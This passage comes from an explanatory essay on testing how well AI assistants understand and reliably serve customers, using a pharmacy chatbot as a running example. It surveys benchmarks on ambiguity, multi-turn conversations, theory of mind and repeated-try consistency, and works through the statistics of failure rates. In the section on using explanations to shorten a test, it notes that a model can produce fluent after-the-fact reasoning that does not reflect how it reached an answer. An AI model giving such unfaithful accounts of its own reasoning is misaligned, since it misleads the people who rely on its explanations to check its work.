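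Su and Healey think the main difficulty is using the customer's reply, but their figures don't isolate that difficulty. A model got credit for asking a question even if it asked about the wrong thing, in which case the simulated user replied "irrelevant". The models were also poor at the underlying task, and got fewer than 40% of the clear questions right. The result does show that a company can't judge its assistant by counting clarifying questions.

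Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score the whole conversation instead. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives a model an ambiguous request without revealing which meaning the user intends. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words, and a simulated user replies. A conversation scores 1 point if the model ends with the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark then lowers the score for every token the model wrote and for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking again once the meaning is clear.

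Ta and colleagues compare this reward with that of a reference strategy, which plans its questions from a list of the possible meanings. The shortfall is the model's regret. Dividing it by the advantage that the reference strategy has over answering at once gives the normalised regret:

normalised regret = (reference reward − model's reward) / (reference reward − reward for answering at once).

A value of 0 means that the model did as well as the reference strategy, and a value of 1 means that it might as well have answered at once. These are the results for four of the models on factual questions:

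| Model | Right meaning | Average turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

On RegretBench, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Llama 4 Scout took nearly twice as many turns, which cancelled almost all the benefit of asking. GPT-4.1 had hardly ever asked in Su and Cardie's test. RegretBench contains only requests whose wording is visibly ambiguous, and it lets the model ask before committing itself, so the same model can behave very differently across settings. A pharmacy would need to measure how often its assistant asks in its own service.

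The reward also penalizes every misreading equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 tie because Gemini is wrong less often but writes more. If the penalty for a misreading were ten times as large and both models behaved as before, the expected loss would be about 1.8 for Gemini and 2.2 for GPT-4.1. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

Difficult users and product searches both made the task harder. When the simulated users contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 2.3 turns instead of 1.1 and found the right meaning 67% of the time instead of 71%. On product searches, the best of three models had a normalised regret of 0.99, so by this measure its questions helped shoppers practically no more than an immediate recommendation would have.

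### Requests that arrive in pieces

Customers often supply missing details unprompted, one message at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects 15 models. They split 600 instructions, for tasks such as coding and arithmetic, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

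The models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces across separate messages than when they received it whole. Their scores fell only about 5% when a single message listed all the pieces, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The researchers also varied the number of pieces for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two were enough to lower their scores.

Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Two customers could therefore give the same details in the same order and get very different results. A gap of around 30 points remained for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini even with the temperature at zero.

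In the transcripts, the models tended to propose a full solution before they had the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their own early attempts, which may explain the result. A person who heard only that Jay was getting ready for a snowball fight would ask for more information.

Newer models lose less accuracy when an instruction arrives in pieces, but they still lose a good deal. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but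 didn't have the smallest loss, so a pharmacy can't pick the most robust model from single-message scores.

Medical conversations show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 two turns later, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Some of this decline may be because follow-up questions are harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that letting the model look up documents doesn't remove the problem, partly because splitting a question changes which documents the search finds. For example, a search for "Can I take these with my heart tablets?" could easily return a leaflet about the wrong drug.

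Li and colleagues tested whether the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but on tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these results would have changed on a rerun even with the original replies in place. Calls to software functions improved most, while code got worse, perhaps because the model no longer had a useful draft to work from.

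Researchers disagree about what the models are failing at. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that they can do the tasks but don't understand what the user wants, and reports that a separate component which rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions reduces the loss significantly. But an explicit request doesn't fully solve the problem. When Laban's simulated user restated everything at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to the 93.0 it achieved with the original instruction. It scored 90.9 when the same pieces were given in a single opening message. The earlier conversation seems to keep hurting performance after the request is clear, which would also explain why a correct summary wasn't enough for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A customer whose chat with the pharmacy's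 assistant has gone wrong will probably do better to start a new chat with everything in the first message than to explain again in the old one.

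## Which behavioural tests separate understanding from imitation?

A pharmacy can't catch every misreading by watching conversations, so it will want to test its assistant before customers use it. If it tries the question about "these" and the heart tablets, with ibuprofen in the basket, the assistant may warn against the combination. An assistant that had worked out what the customer meant would give this warning, but so would one that warns whenever a painkiller and a heart medicine appear in the same conversation.

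Suppose the pharmacy initially considers its assistant equally likely to understand messages or only match words. It expects an assistant that understands to pass the test 95% of the time, and one that only matches words to pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability that its assistant understands is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the pharmacy has learned almost nothing. It then sends the same message with paracetamol in the basket instead, so the right answer is now yes. If an assistant that understands still passes 95% of the time, but one that only matches words passes just 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%.

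In general, a pass multiplies the odds that a system understands by

P(pass | it understands) / P(pass | it doesn't).

A pass is therefore strong evidence only if a system without understanding would probably have failed. Making a test harder doesn't guarantee this, since a system that only matches words against a good drug table could pass a difficult pharmacology exam. The strength of the evidence also depends on which imitators the tester has thought of, and nobody can think of them all. But the pharmacy only needs to rule out shortcuts that work in the test and fail in the shop, because a shortcut that gave the right answer throughout the scope of the pharmacy's claim would do customers no harm.

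### What an exam assumes about the person taking it

A few hundred questions are usually enough to judge whether a medical student can treat patients with thousands of different complaints. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with a question or two.

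The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set is a minimal set of examples such that anyone whose interpretation is in F_h and agrees with f* on all the examples must hold f*. A person who labels every example in a keystone set correctly has therefore understood the concept.

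A test designed for people can show that a language model understands a concept only if models have no misunderstandings that people lack. Suppose everyone believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables or, mistakenly, of 5, 8 and 5. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, meaning that it is enough to test whether a person understands haiku, because only people who are mistaken will accept it. A model that accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables would pass this test, because the poem has 18, but it would also wrongly accept a poem with lines of 6, 6 and 5. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing the test without understanding the concept "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

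A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. The score is a sound measure of reliability on those questions, but we can't assume the model will be as reliable with half-finished sentences from pharmacy customers.

### Defining a concept and using it

To measure how common potemkins are, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers argued that a person who can define a concept can usually use it, so they then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

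| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate. A model that guessed at random would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so after doubling, a rate of 1 means guessing. Critics complain that this inflates the result, and a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models got most of the questions wrong. However, the researchers didn't double the other two rates, so critics who halve all three make the models look better than they were.

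A more serious objection is that people also define concepts better than they apply them, as when students memorise definitions for exams. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with selected examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o accurately explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then correctly labels them as not rhyming. These examples are striking, but the researchers didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks, so the rates can't show how much worse the models are than people.

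Some of the generation errors may also have little to do with the concept. A model could write a good analogy but fail because it left out the word "gravity". One instruction, read literally, requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice. No such game exists, because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game get the same payoff.

The researchers also measured how often models contradict themselves, which requires no comparison with humans. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which generates its reasoning before answering, only about 1.5% of the time. A model that rarely contradicts itself can still often be wrong. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself less than 5% of the time but misclassified about 27% of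 the examples it was given.

No one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026, so these rates describe systems that developers have since replaced. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Even if an assistant defines an NSAID perfectly, the pharmacy should still check that it recognises naproxen as one.

### False-belief stories

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know, believe and want, raise the same difficulty. The pharmacy's assistant needs some of this ability to realise, for example, that a customer doesn't know what "NSAID" means. The best-known test is the false-belief task, which psychologists introduced in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave the room. Someone else moves the object while that person is away, and the child has to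 say where the person will look for it. A child who has tracked only the object, and not the person's belief about it, will name the new place instead of the old one.

Language models began to pass false-belief tests a few years ago, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). A model may have read the classic stories along with their answers, so one study used 40 new ones, written by a research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. A model can't recall the answer to a new story, but it could still have learned the plot. The rule "name the place where the object was before the person left" gives the right answer to every story of this kind and requires no grasp of belief.

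In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested for shortcuts like this with perturbations, small changes that should alter the answer. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories but gave the same answers to altered ones. Ullman concluded that these models probably did not have theory of mind.

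Pi and colleagues later examined such errors and found that many disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, for instance that a person can see into a transparent bag. They argue that the models could represent beliefs but didn't work out what the person could see. This makes the errors weaker evidence that the models lack theory of mind, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

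### The flower in plain view

Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model, the last both with and without reasoning before it answered. On classic false-belief stories, Grok 3 mini made the only mistake, on a question about what one character believes that another believes. GPT-5 also got full marks on stories about lies, sarcasm, white lies and double bluffs.

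The researchers then wrote new altered stories based on Ullman's, because the originals might have been in the models' training data. With its working turned on, Claude got full marks on five of the seven stories they scored, but with it turned off, on only one. In one story, Jake puts toys into a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Without its working, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, and they gave it half marks. The correction would not help a customer who had already acted on the first answer.

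All the models did badly on two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back, not knowing what has happened in the room. In the standard story, the flower would be inside the chest, and Adu would look for it there. But here the flower is on top of the suitcase, where he would see it as he came in.

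In the summary of its working, Claude traced each move correctly and noted that Adu hadn't seen Lin move the flower. It then called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. That reasoning would be sound if the flower were shut away, but Claude missed the significance of the word "on". None of the models got any marks on this story. In the other difficult one, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got any marks, averaging half.

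De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find these changes trivial because they picture the room, whereas a language model would have to work it out from words. Their results give this some support. The models mostly did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, where the text includes the reminder "so you can see what is inside", which the bag story lacks. But the bag and flower stories also follow the famous plot of the moved object, and the shoe-box story doesn't, so that plot could have misled the models instead.

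Another version of the story, which says that Adu can see the tops of the chest and the suitcase from the door, could help separate these explanations. If models then answered "suitcase", their earlier error probably came from failing to work out what Adu could see. If they still answered "chest", the familiar plot would be the likelier cause. De Haan and colleagues didn't give the altered stories to people. Doing so would also help, because some readers might take "He doesn't know what happened in the room" as a hint that Adu hasn't noticed the flower.

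The pharmacy could run into this problem with a shared account. A customer puts ibuprofen in the basket and closes the page. Her husband replaces it with paracetamol. She comes back, sees paracetamol in the basket and types, "Can I take these with my heart tablets?" An assistant that followed the plot of the classic story would treat her question as being about the ibuprofen, as if she didn't know about the change.

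### When a failure is bad bookkeeping

A low score on a theory-of-mind test is also hard to interpret. The stories in recent tests are long, and a model may lose track of who was in which room before it starts reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested this by having an ordinary program do the tracking. A language model translated each story into a list of formal actions, such as "Mary moves to the kitchen". The program carried out these actions one at a time and recorded the state of the world after each. The model was then given this record and answered the question.

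On a test about people moving around a house, this raised GPT-4o's score from 61% to 88% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 69% to 91%. People score about 83%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such tests mostly because their parsing and tracking are unreliable, and less because of their reasoning about beliefs.

Their detailed results suggest a slightly different conclusion for this test. Claude already scored 93% on questions about beliefs and didn't improve. Nearly all of its gain came on questions about people's goals, where its score rose from 52% to 89%. The program also recorded which objects each character had seen, so it did some of the belief tracking itself. When the researchers examined 40 of the remaining errors on this test and a similar one, 27 were mistakes in reasoning from a correct record.

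The distinction affects how to fix a failure. If the pharmacy's assistant fails because it has lost track of what is in the basket, the shop's software can list the current contents in every message. Improving that list won't help if the assistant already has it and still misjudges what the customer knows.

### Predicting a belief and acting on it

Most of these tests check whether a model can state what somebody believes or will do, but an assistant also has to use this information. One that can say "this customer doesn't know what an NSAID is" may still tell her about NSAIDs and factor Xa inhibitors. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to predict other people's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind. We take for granted that a person who can predict others' behaviour will use those predictions when adapting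 to it.

Riemer and colleagues showed how much the two can differ in a game of rock, paper, scissors. The opponent made the same move, such as rock, in all 100 rounds. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which here is the average number of points per round by which a player falls short of the best possible response. Someone who chooses among the three moves at random scores 0 on average, so their regret is 1.

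Predicting an opponent's moves well did not guarantee playing well, or vice versa. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1 had a regret of only 0.07, but its predictions were right just 64% of the time.

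These models are now old, but other researchers have found similar gaps with stories. *SimpleToM* (2024) found that models could usually say what a character knew, yet struggled to use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures the gap as accuracy on questions about mental states minus accuracy on questions that require using them. The paper also reports both accuracies, because a model that scores 95% and 93% has the same gap as one that scores 30% and 28%.

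The evidence on more recent models is mixed. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real conversations between people, such as counselling sessions. In one task, models read part of a conversation and chose which of four descriptions fitted a speaker's beliefs, wishes, emotions or trust. In another, they saw only a description of the speaker's state of mind and chose which of four continuations followed from it. GPT-5 got 93–95% of the descriptions right but only 15–17% of the continuations. Gemini 3 Pro got at least 97% of the descriptions and 80–87% of the continuations right.

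GPT-5 scored below the 25% expected from guessing when choosing how a conversation continues, so something drew it towards the wrong options. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the right one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose to between 62% and 95%, depending on the type of conversation. The test with unrelated continuations may mostly measure whether a model can match topics, while the original may partly measure whether it can reject the particular kind of wrong answer that GPT-4o writes.

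A professional counsellor got all 20 items in a sample of the hard version right, so it is possible to pass. But ordinary people scored only 24–32% on the descriptions, which is close to guessing and far below most of the models. Perhaps they lost concentration, as Yadav and colleagues suggest. But if attentive people also disagreed with the answer key, a model's 95% would mean only that it describes people as the key does.

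The researchers also checked whether Gemini 3 Pro had memorised the answers. They changed the descriptions so that none of the continuations fitted, and Gemini correctly chose "none of the above" 80–95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can evidently pass this check without being able to do the task. Mistral 24B chose "none of the above" 97–99% of the time but got only 5–8% of the original items right.

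In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested functional theory of mind more directly, by having models move people and objects around a simulated building to give characters particular beliefs. To make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants, who had first passed two simple versions. Its success varied more than theirs across settings, such as a hospital and a wedding.

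Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. When false beliefs were involved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high for answering questions as for acting. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so it showed almost no gap between literal and functional theory of mind on this test, while its gap on *DialToM* is nearly 80 percentage points. Because the gap depends heavily on the task, and developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5, a pharmacy can't rely on a published figure for its assistant and will have to test the assistant on the pharmacy's own work.

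### Building a test that discriminates

The pharmacy could start with one question, about ibuprofen and the heart tablets, and vary it. The last column shows how an assistant would do if it gave every customer the same warning about ibuprofen.

| Version | Right response | Assistant that always warns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Warn against the ibuprofen | Passes |
| "ok to have thees w my hart pills?" | Warn against the ibuprofen | Passes |
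| Only paracetamol discussed and in the basket | Say that it is usually fine | Fails |
| "Can my mum take these with her heart tablets?" | Ask which tablets she takes | Fails |
| Husband has swapped the ibuprofen for paracetamol, and the customer can see this | Answer about the paracetamol | Fails |
| Customer accepts an offer to replace the ibuprofen | Change that item and leave the apixaban refill alone | Fails |

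This useless assistant would score 100% on a test with only the first two versions. It would score 33% on all six, which might still look like partial understanding. If the pharmacy gives credit for a case only when the assistant gets every version right, the score is zero. The test also needs the misspelled version, because without it an assistant that changed its answer whenever the wording changed could look sensitive to meaning.

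The pharmacy can estimate how likely a system without understanding is to pass by building a few such systems and testing them. One program could always warn. Another could receive the basket but not the customer's message, and a third could receive the message but not the basket. If the program that doesn't receive the message gets 80% of the cases right, a score of 85% for the assistant is only weak evidence that it can interpret messages.

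Pharmacists should take the test too, and they should see exactly what the assistant sees, since questioning the customer in person would make the test easier. If the pharmacists agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree among themselves, the case may not have a single right answer, and failing it is weak evidence against the assistant.

For the last version in the table, the pharmacy should score the order, not the assistant's description of it. When the assistant fails, the pharmacy can locate the fault by asking it which tablets "these" refers to, or by rerunning the case with the drug named in the message. If naming the drug fixes the answer, the assistant had probably misunderstood the customer. Otherwise, the fault is probably in its knowledge of medicines or in how it uses that knowledge.

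The cases should come from real customer messages, with personal details removed. The pharmacy should keep some cases private, because a later model may have been trained on any public case and its right answer.

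## How much testing is enough?

Suppose the pharmacy has built a good test from real customer messages, and the assistant passes every case. The pharmacy still has to decide whether the test has enough cases, because an assistant that misreads 1% of customers has a 37% chance of passing 100 cases without a mistake.

### A passing grade and a ceiling

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding so that a tester can check for it by sampling. They start with a set of questions, the frequency of each, and a rule that marks every answer from 0 ("ridiculous") to 1. A system understands the subject if its average mark reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is below a very low limit.

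The questions and their frequencies correspond to the scope D of the pharmacy's claim, and the ceiling is a failure rate ε for the worst errors only. A correct warning full of jargon might score 0.4, while telling a customer that ibuprofen is fine with apixaban would score 0. A high average alone doesn't rule out answers that score 0, because an assistant that scores 0.95 on 99% of questions and 0 on the rest still averages 0.94.

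The mark for "I don't know" should depend on the question and the information available. It is a ridiculous answer to "What is 1 + 1?" but a very good one to a question nobody has solved. The pharmacy's assistant should get a high mark for saying it can't tell which heart tablets a customer takes if the prescription record is out of date, but a low one if the customer has just named them.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, r, by considering how long a user should be able to go without one. For a 95% chance of no ridiculous answers in 100 questions, r must satisfy (1 − r)^100 ≥ 0.95, so it can be at most about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

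### What a faultless run shows

If an assistant fails at rate r, the probability that it passes n randomly drawn questions in a row is (1 − r)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a faultless run becomes. The pharmacy can therefore look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. Writing δ for the 5%, it solves (1 − r)^n = δ and gets

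r = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 1,000 faultless answers, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. For large n, the result is close to 3/n.

| Faultless answers | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in 20,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 60 |
| 5,800 | 0.052% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 6 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

Here, 95% confidence means that an assistant with a higher failure rate would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is lower, which also depends on what the pharmacy knew beforehand.

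Establishing a ceiling of about 0.0005 therefore takes roughly 5,800 faultless answers, 58 times the 100 questions that the user is supposed to get through safely. The ratio stays the same for longer runs, so the tester needs about 58,000 faultless answers if the user should get through 1,000 questions.

A system that gives a few ridiculous answers needs a much longer test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that with three ridiculous answers in 10,000, the true rate could be as high as 0.094%, which is too high, while three in 100,000 would be acceptable. The average mark is easier to establish. A system that averages 0.9 on 100 questions has a true average of at least 0.81, again with 95% confidence, and on 1,000 questions this rises to 0.875. Their rule of thumb is 1,000 questions to establish the average and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. If a person must grade each answer for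 $10, the longer test costs $100,000.

The pharmacy can save money by focusing its tests on the questions that could do harm. Suppose it wants to show that no more than one of its 20,000 questions a month gets a dangerous answer. If it sampled from all its questions, it would have to check about 60,000 answers, or three months of messages, and find none that were dangerous. But suppose only questions about combining medicines can get a dangerous answer, and these make up 5% of the total, or 1,000 a month. The pharmacy can then sample only these and show that their failure rate is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 answers with none dangerous. The sample of 60,000 would have included about 3,000 of these questions too, and the other 57,000 would have been about things like opening hours and plasters.

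These figures hold only if each question is an independent random sample from the messages the pharmacy's claim covers. They don't apply to other kinds of messages. They also don't apply if the pharmacy finds two errors in 1,000 questions, fixes them and reruns the same 1,000. A second run without errors shows that the fixes worked on those two questions, but the pharmacy needs a new sample to estimate how many similar errors remain.

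### Using explanations to shorten the test

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that if a system states the procedure it used, a tester can check the procedure, give credit for every question it covers, and sample only from the rest. Similarly, teachers learn more from an exam that asks pupils to explain their answers, because a pupil who sets out the right method for long multiplication can probably do many sums that weren't on the paper.

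If sound procedures cover a share s of the questions, the bound for a faultless run becomes

r = (1 − s) × (1 − δ^(1/n)),

where n now counts only questions from the uncovered part. With half the questions covered, a ceiling of 0.0005 takes about 2,900 faultless answers instead of 5,800. The saving for the average mark can be larger, up to a factor of four, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

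This works only if the system really used the procedure it states and would use it on every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state both assumptions, but neither is safe for a language model. The model's explanation is more generated text, which need not describe how it reached the answer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that a model can produce fluent reasoning after the fact, and that a correct answer can follow an invalid argument.

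Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an example from November 2023 in which a user asked ChatGPT which of two events, B or C, had started first. The facts provided didn't settle the question. ChatGPT answered that C had started after B, "since C ended before B". When the user asked whether it was sure, it said that C had started first and gave an equally smooth explanation. For this reason, they would give credit only for an unambiguous procedure, such as a piece of code or a lookup table.

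The pharmacy can make the assumption true by building the procedure into its software. The assistant passes two drug names to an ordinary program, which looks them up in a table of interactions. Pharmacists check the table once, and the program then returns the same entry for the same pair every time. But the assistant still has to work out which two names to pass on, and checking the table doesn't show whether it gets them right. Explanations can therefore replace much of the testing on pharmacology, but little of the testing on whether the assistant understands the customer.

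Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time "can't be said to understand nontrivial domains". They based this on general experience and on conversations like the one about the two events, and didn't run their own procedure on any model. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so their conclusion doesn't cover current models, but the arithmetic applies to any system.

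### Getting the same question right every time

A failure rate doesn't show how the failures are spread. A steady assistant that always fails on the same 10% of questions has the same failure rate as an erratic one that has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers. If four customers ask the same question, the chance that all four get a correct answer is 90% with the steady assistant but only 66% (0.9^4) with the erratic one.

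The metric pass^k is the probability that a system answers the same item correctly on all of k tries, while pass@k is the probability that it succeeds on at least one. As k increases, pass^k falls and pass@k rises.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used both measures to test 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, had every model try every question six times. Suppose a model succeeds on five of its six tries. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of these leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3. Its pass@4 is 1, because any four tries include a success. In general, with c correct answers in n tries,

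pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c correct tries) / (ways to choose k of all n tries).

Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 0.48 instead, but that treats 5/6 as the model's true success rate, when it is only an estimate from six tries. Counting combinations gives the right result on average over many questions, though it looks harsh for a single one.

The benchmark has 136 families of four prompts. Each family has an original and three variants, which might rename the people, reorder the clauses or change the picture while keeping the same task. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it tries each of the four prompts four times.

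| Model | One try | All four tries at one prompt | All sixteen tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best. If its failures were random, a success rate of 97.8% would give it only a 70% chance of getting all sixteen answers right (0.978^16). The actual figure was 92.4%, so its failures must be concentrated on a few prompts. Its score also hardly drops between one try and four, so it gets a given prompt either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, is far more erratic.

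Success on one prompt did not guarantee success on its variants. For the twelve best models, in 61–85% of the families with any failure, only one of the four prompts caused failures, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. A tester who picked one prompt at random from such a family would miss the problem three times in four. This supports giving the pharmacy's assistant credit for a question only when it gets every version right.

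How much a model reasons before it answers also matters. At the low-effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on one try fell by three points, to 94.9%, but its score on all sixteen tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. If the pharmacy tests its assistant at high effort and then lowers the setting to save money, it hasn't tested the assistant its customers will use.

Pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds at the same task in all k attempts, can't replace the failure rate, because a customer who asks one question faces the same risk from a steady assistant as from an erratic one with the same failure rate. Pass^k matters more when somebody depends on repeated success. If a customer has the assistant reorder her apixaban every month, and it fails at random 1% of the time, she has an 11% chance of at least one failed order in a year.

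Repeating questions is also no substitute for asking new ones. Suppose the pharmacy asks 1,000 questions six times each and gets 6,000 correct replies. If the assistant is consistent, it will pass every repeat of a question it has passed once, so the formula should count 1,000 passes rather than 6,000.

### Do people do better?

Kelly and colleagues' results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models, although the researchers describe their tasks as easy for people. Four people each tried the original prompt in every family once, without a calculator or other tools, and got 80.3% right. The researchers then discarded every prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised the score to 90.8%, still below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on one try. A reviewer attributed all the remaining errors to carelessness or other human mistakes rather than faulty questions.

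No one tested people on all sixteen tries in a family. If their mistakes were random, they would pass only about 21% of families (0.908^16), but they would pass many more if the mistakes were concentrated on particular prompts, as Astra's are.

The pharmacy also can't use the scores to estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use, because the test questions were chosen for their difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way. The comparison between models is still reasonably fair, because 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts.

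About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and a text-based pharmacy assistant rarely has to interpret one. The more relevant errors are the 8% in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that had changed. Models made a similar mistake in the story about Adu's flower.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

An assistant that can change orders has more ways to fail than one that only answers questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves searching the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained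 mistakes such as wrong answer keys.

The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made some of the tools fail. They used the results to score each of four properties from 0 to 1.

| Property | Main formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed | Five successes in five tries score 1, four score 0.36, and none score 1 |
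| Robustness | Accuracy after a harmless change ÷ accuracy before it, up to 1 | If rewording lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%, the score is 0.85 |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure | An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails |
| Safety | 1 − probability of breaking a rule × average severity | If 2% of tasks break a rule, with an average severity of 0.5, the score is 0.99 |

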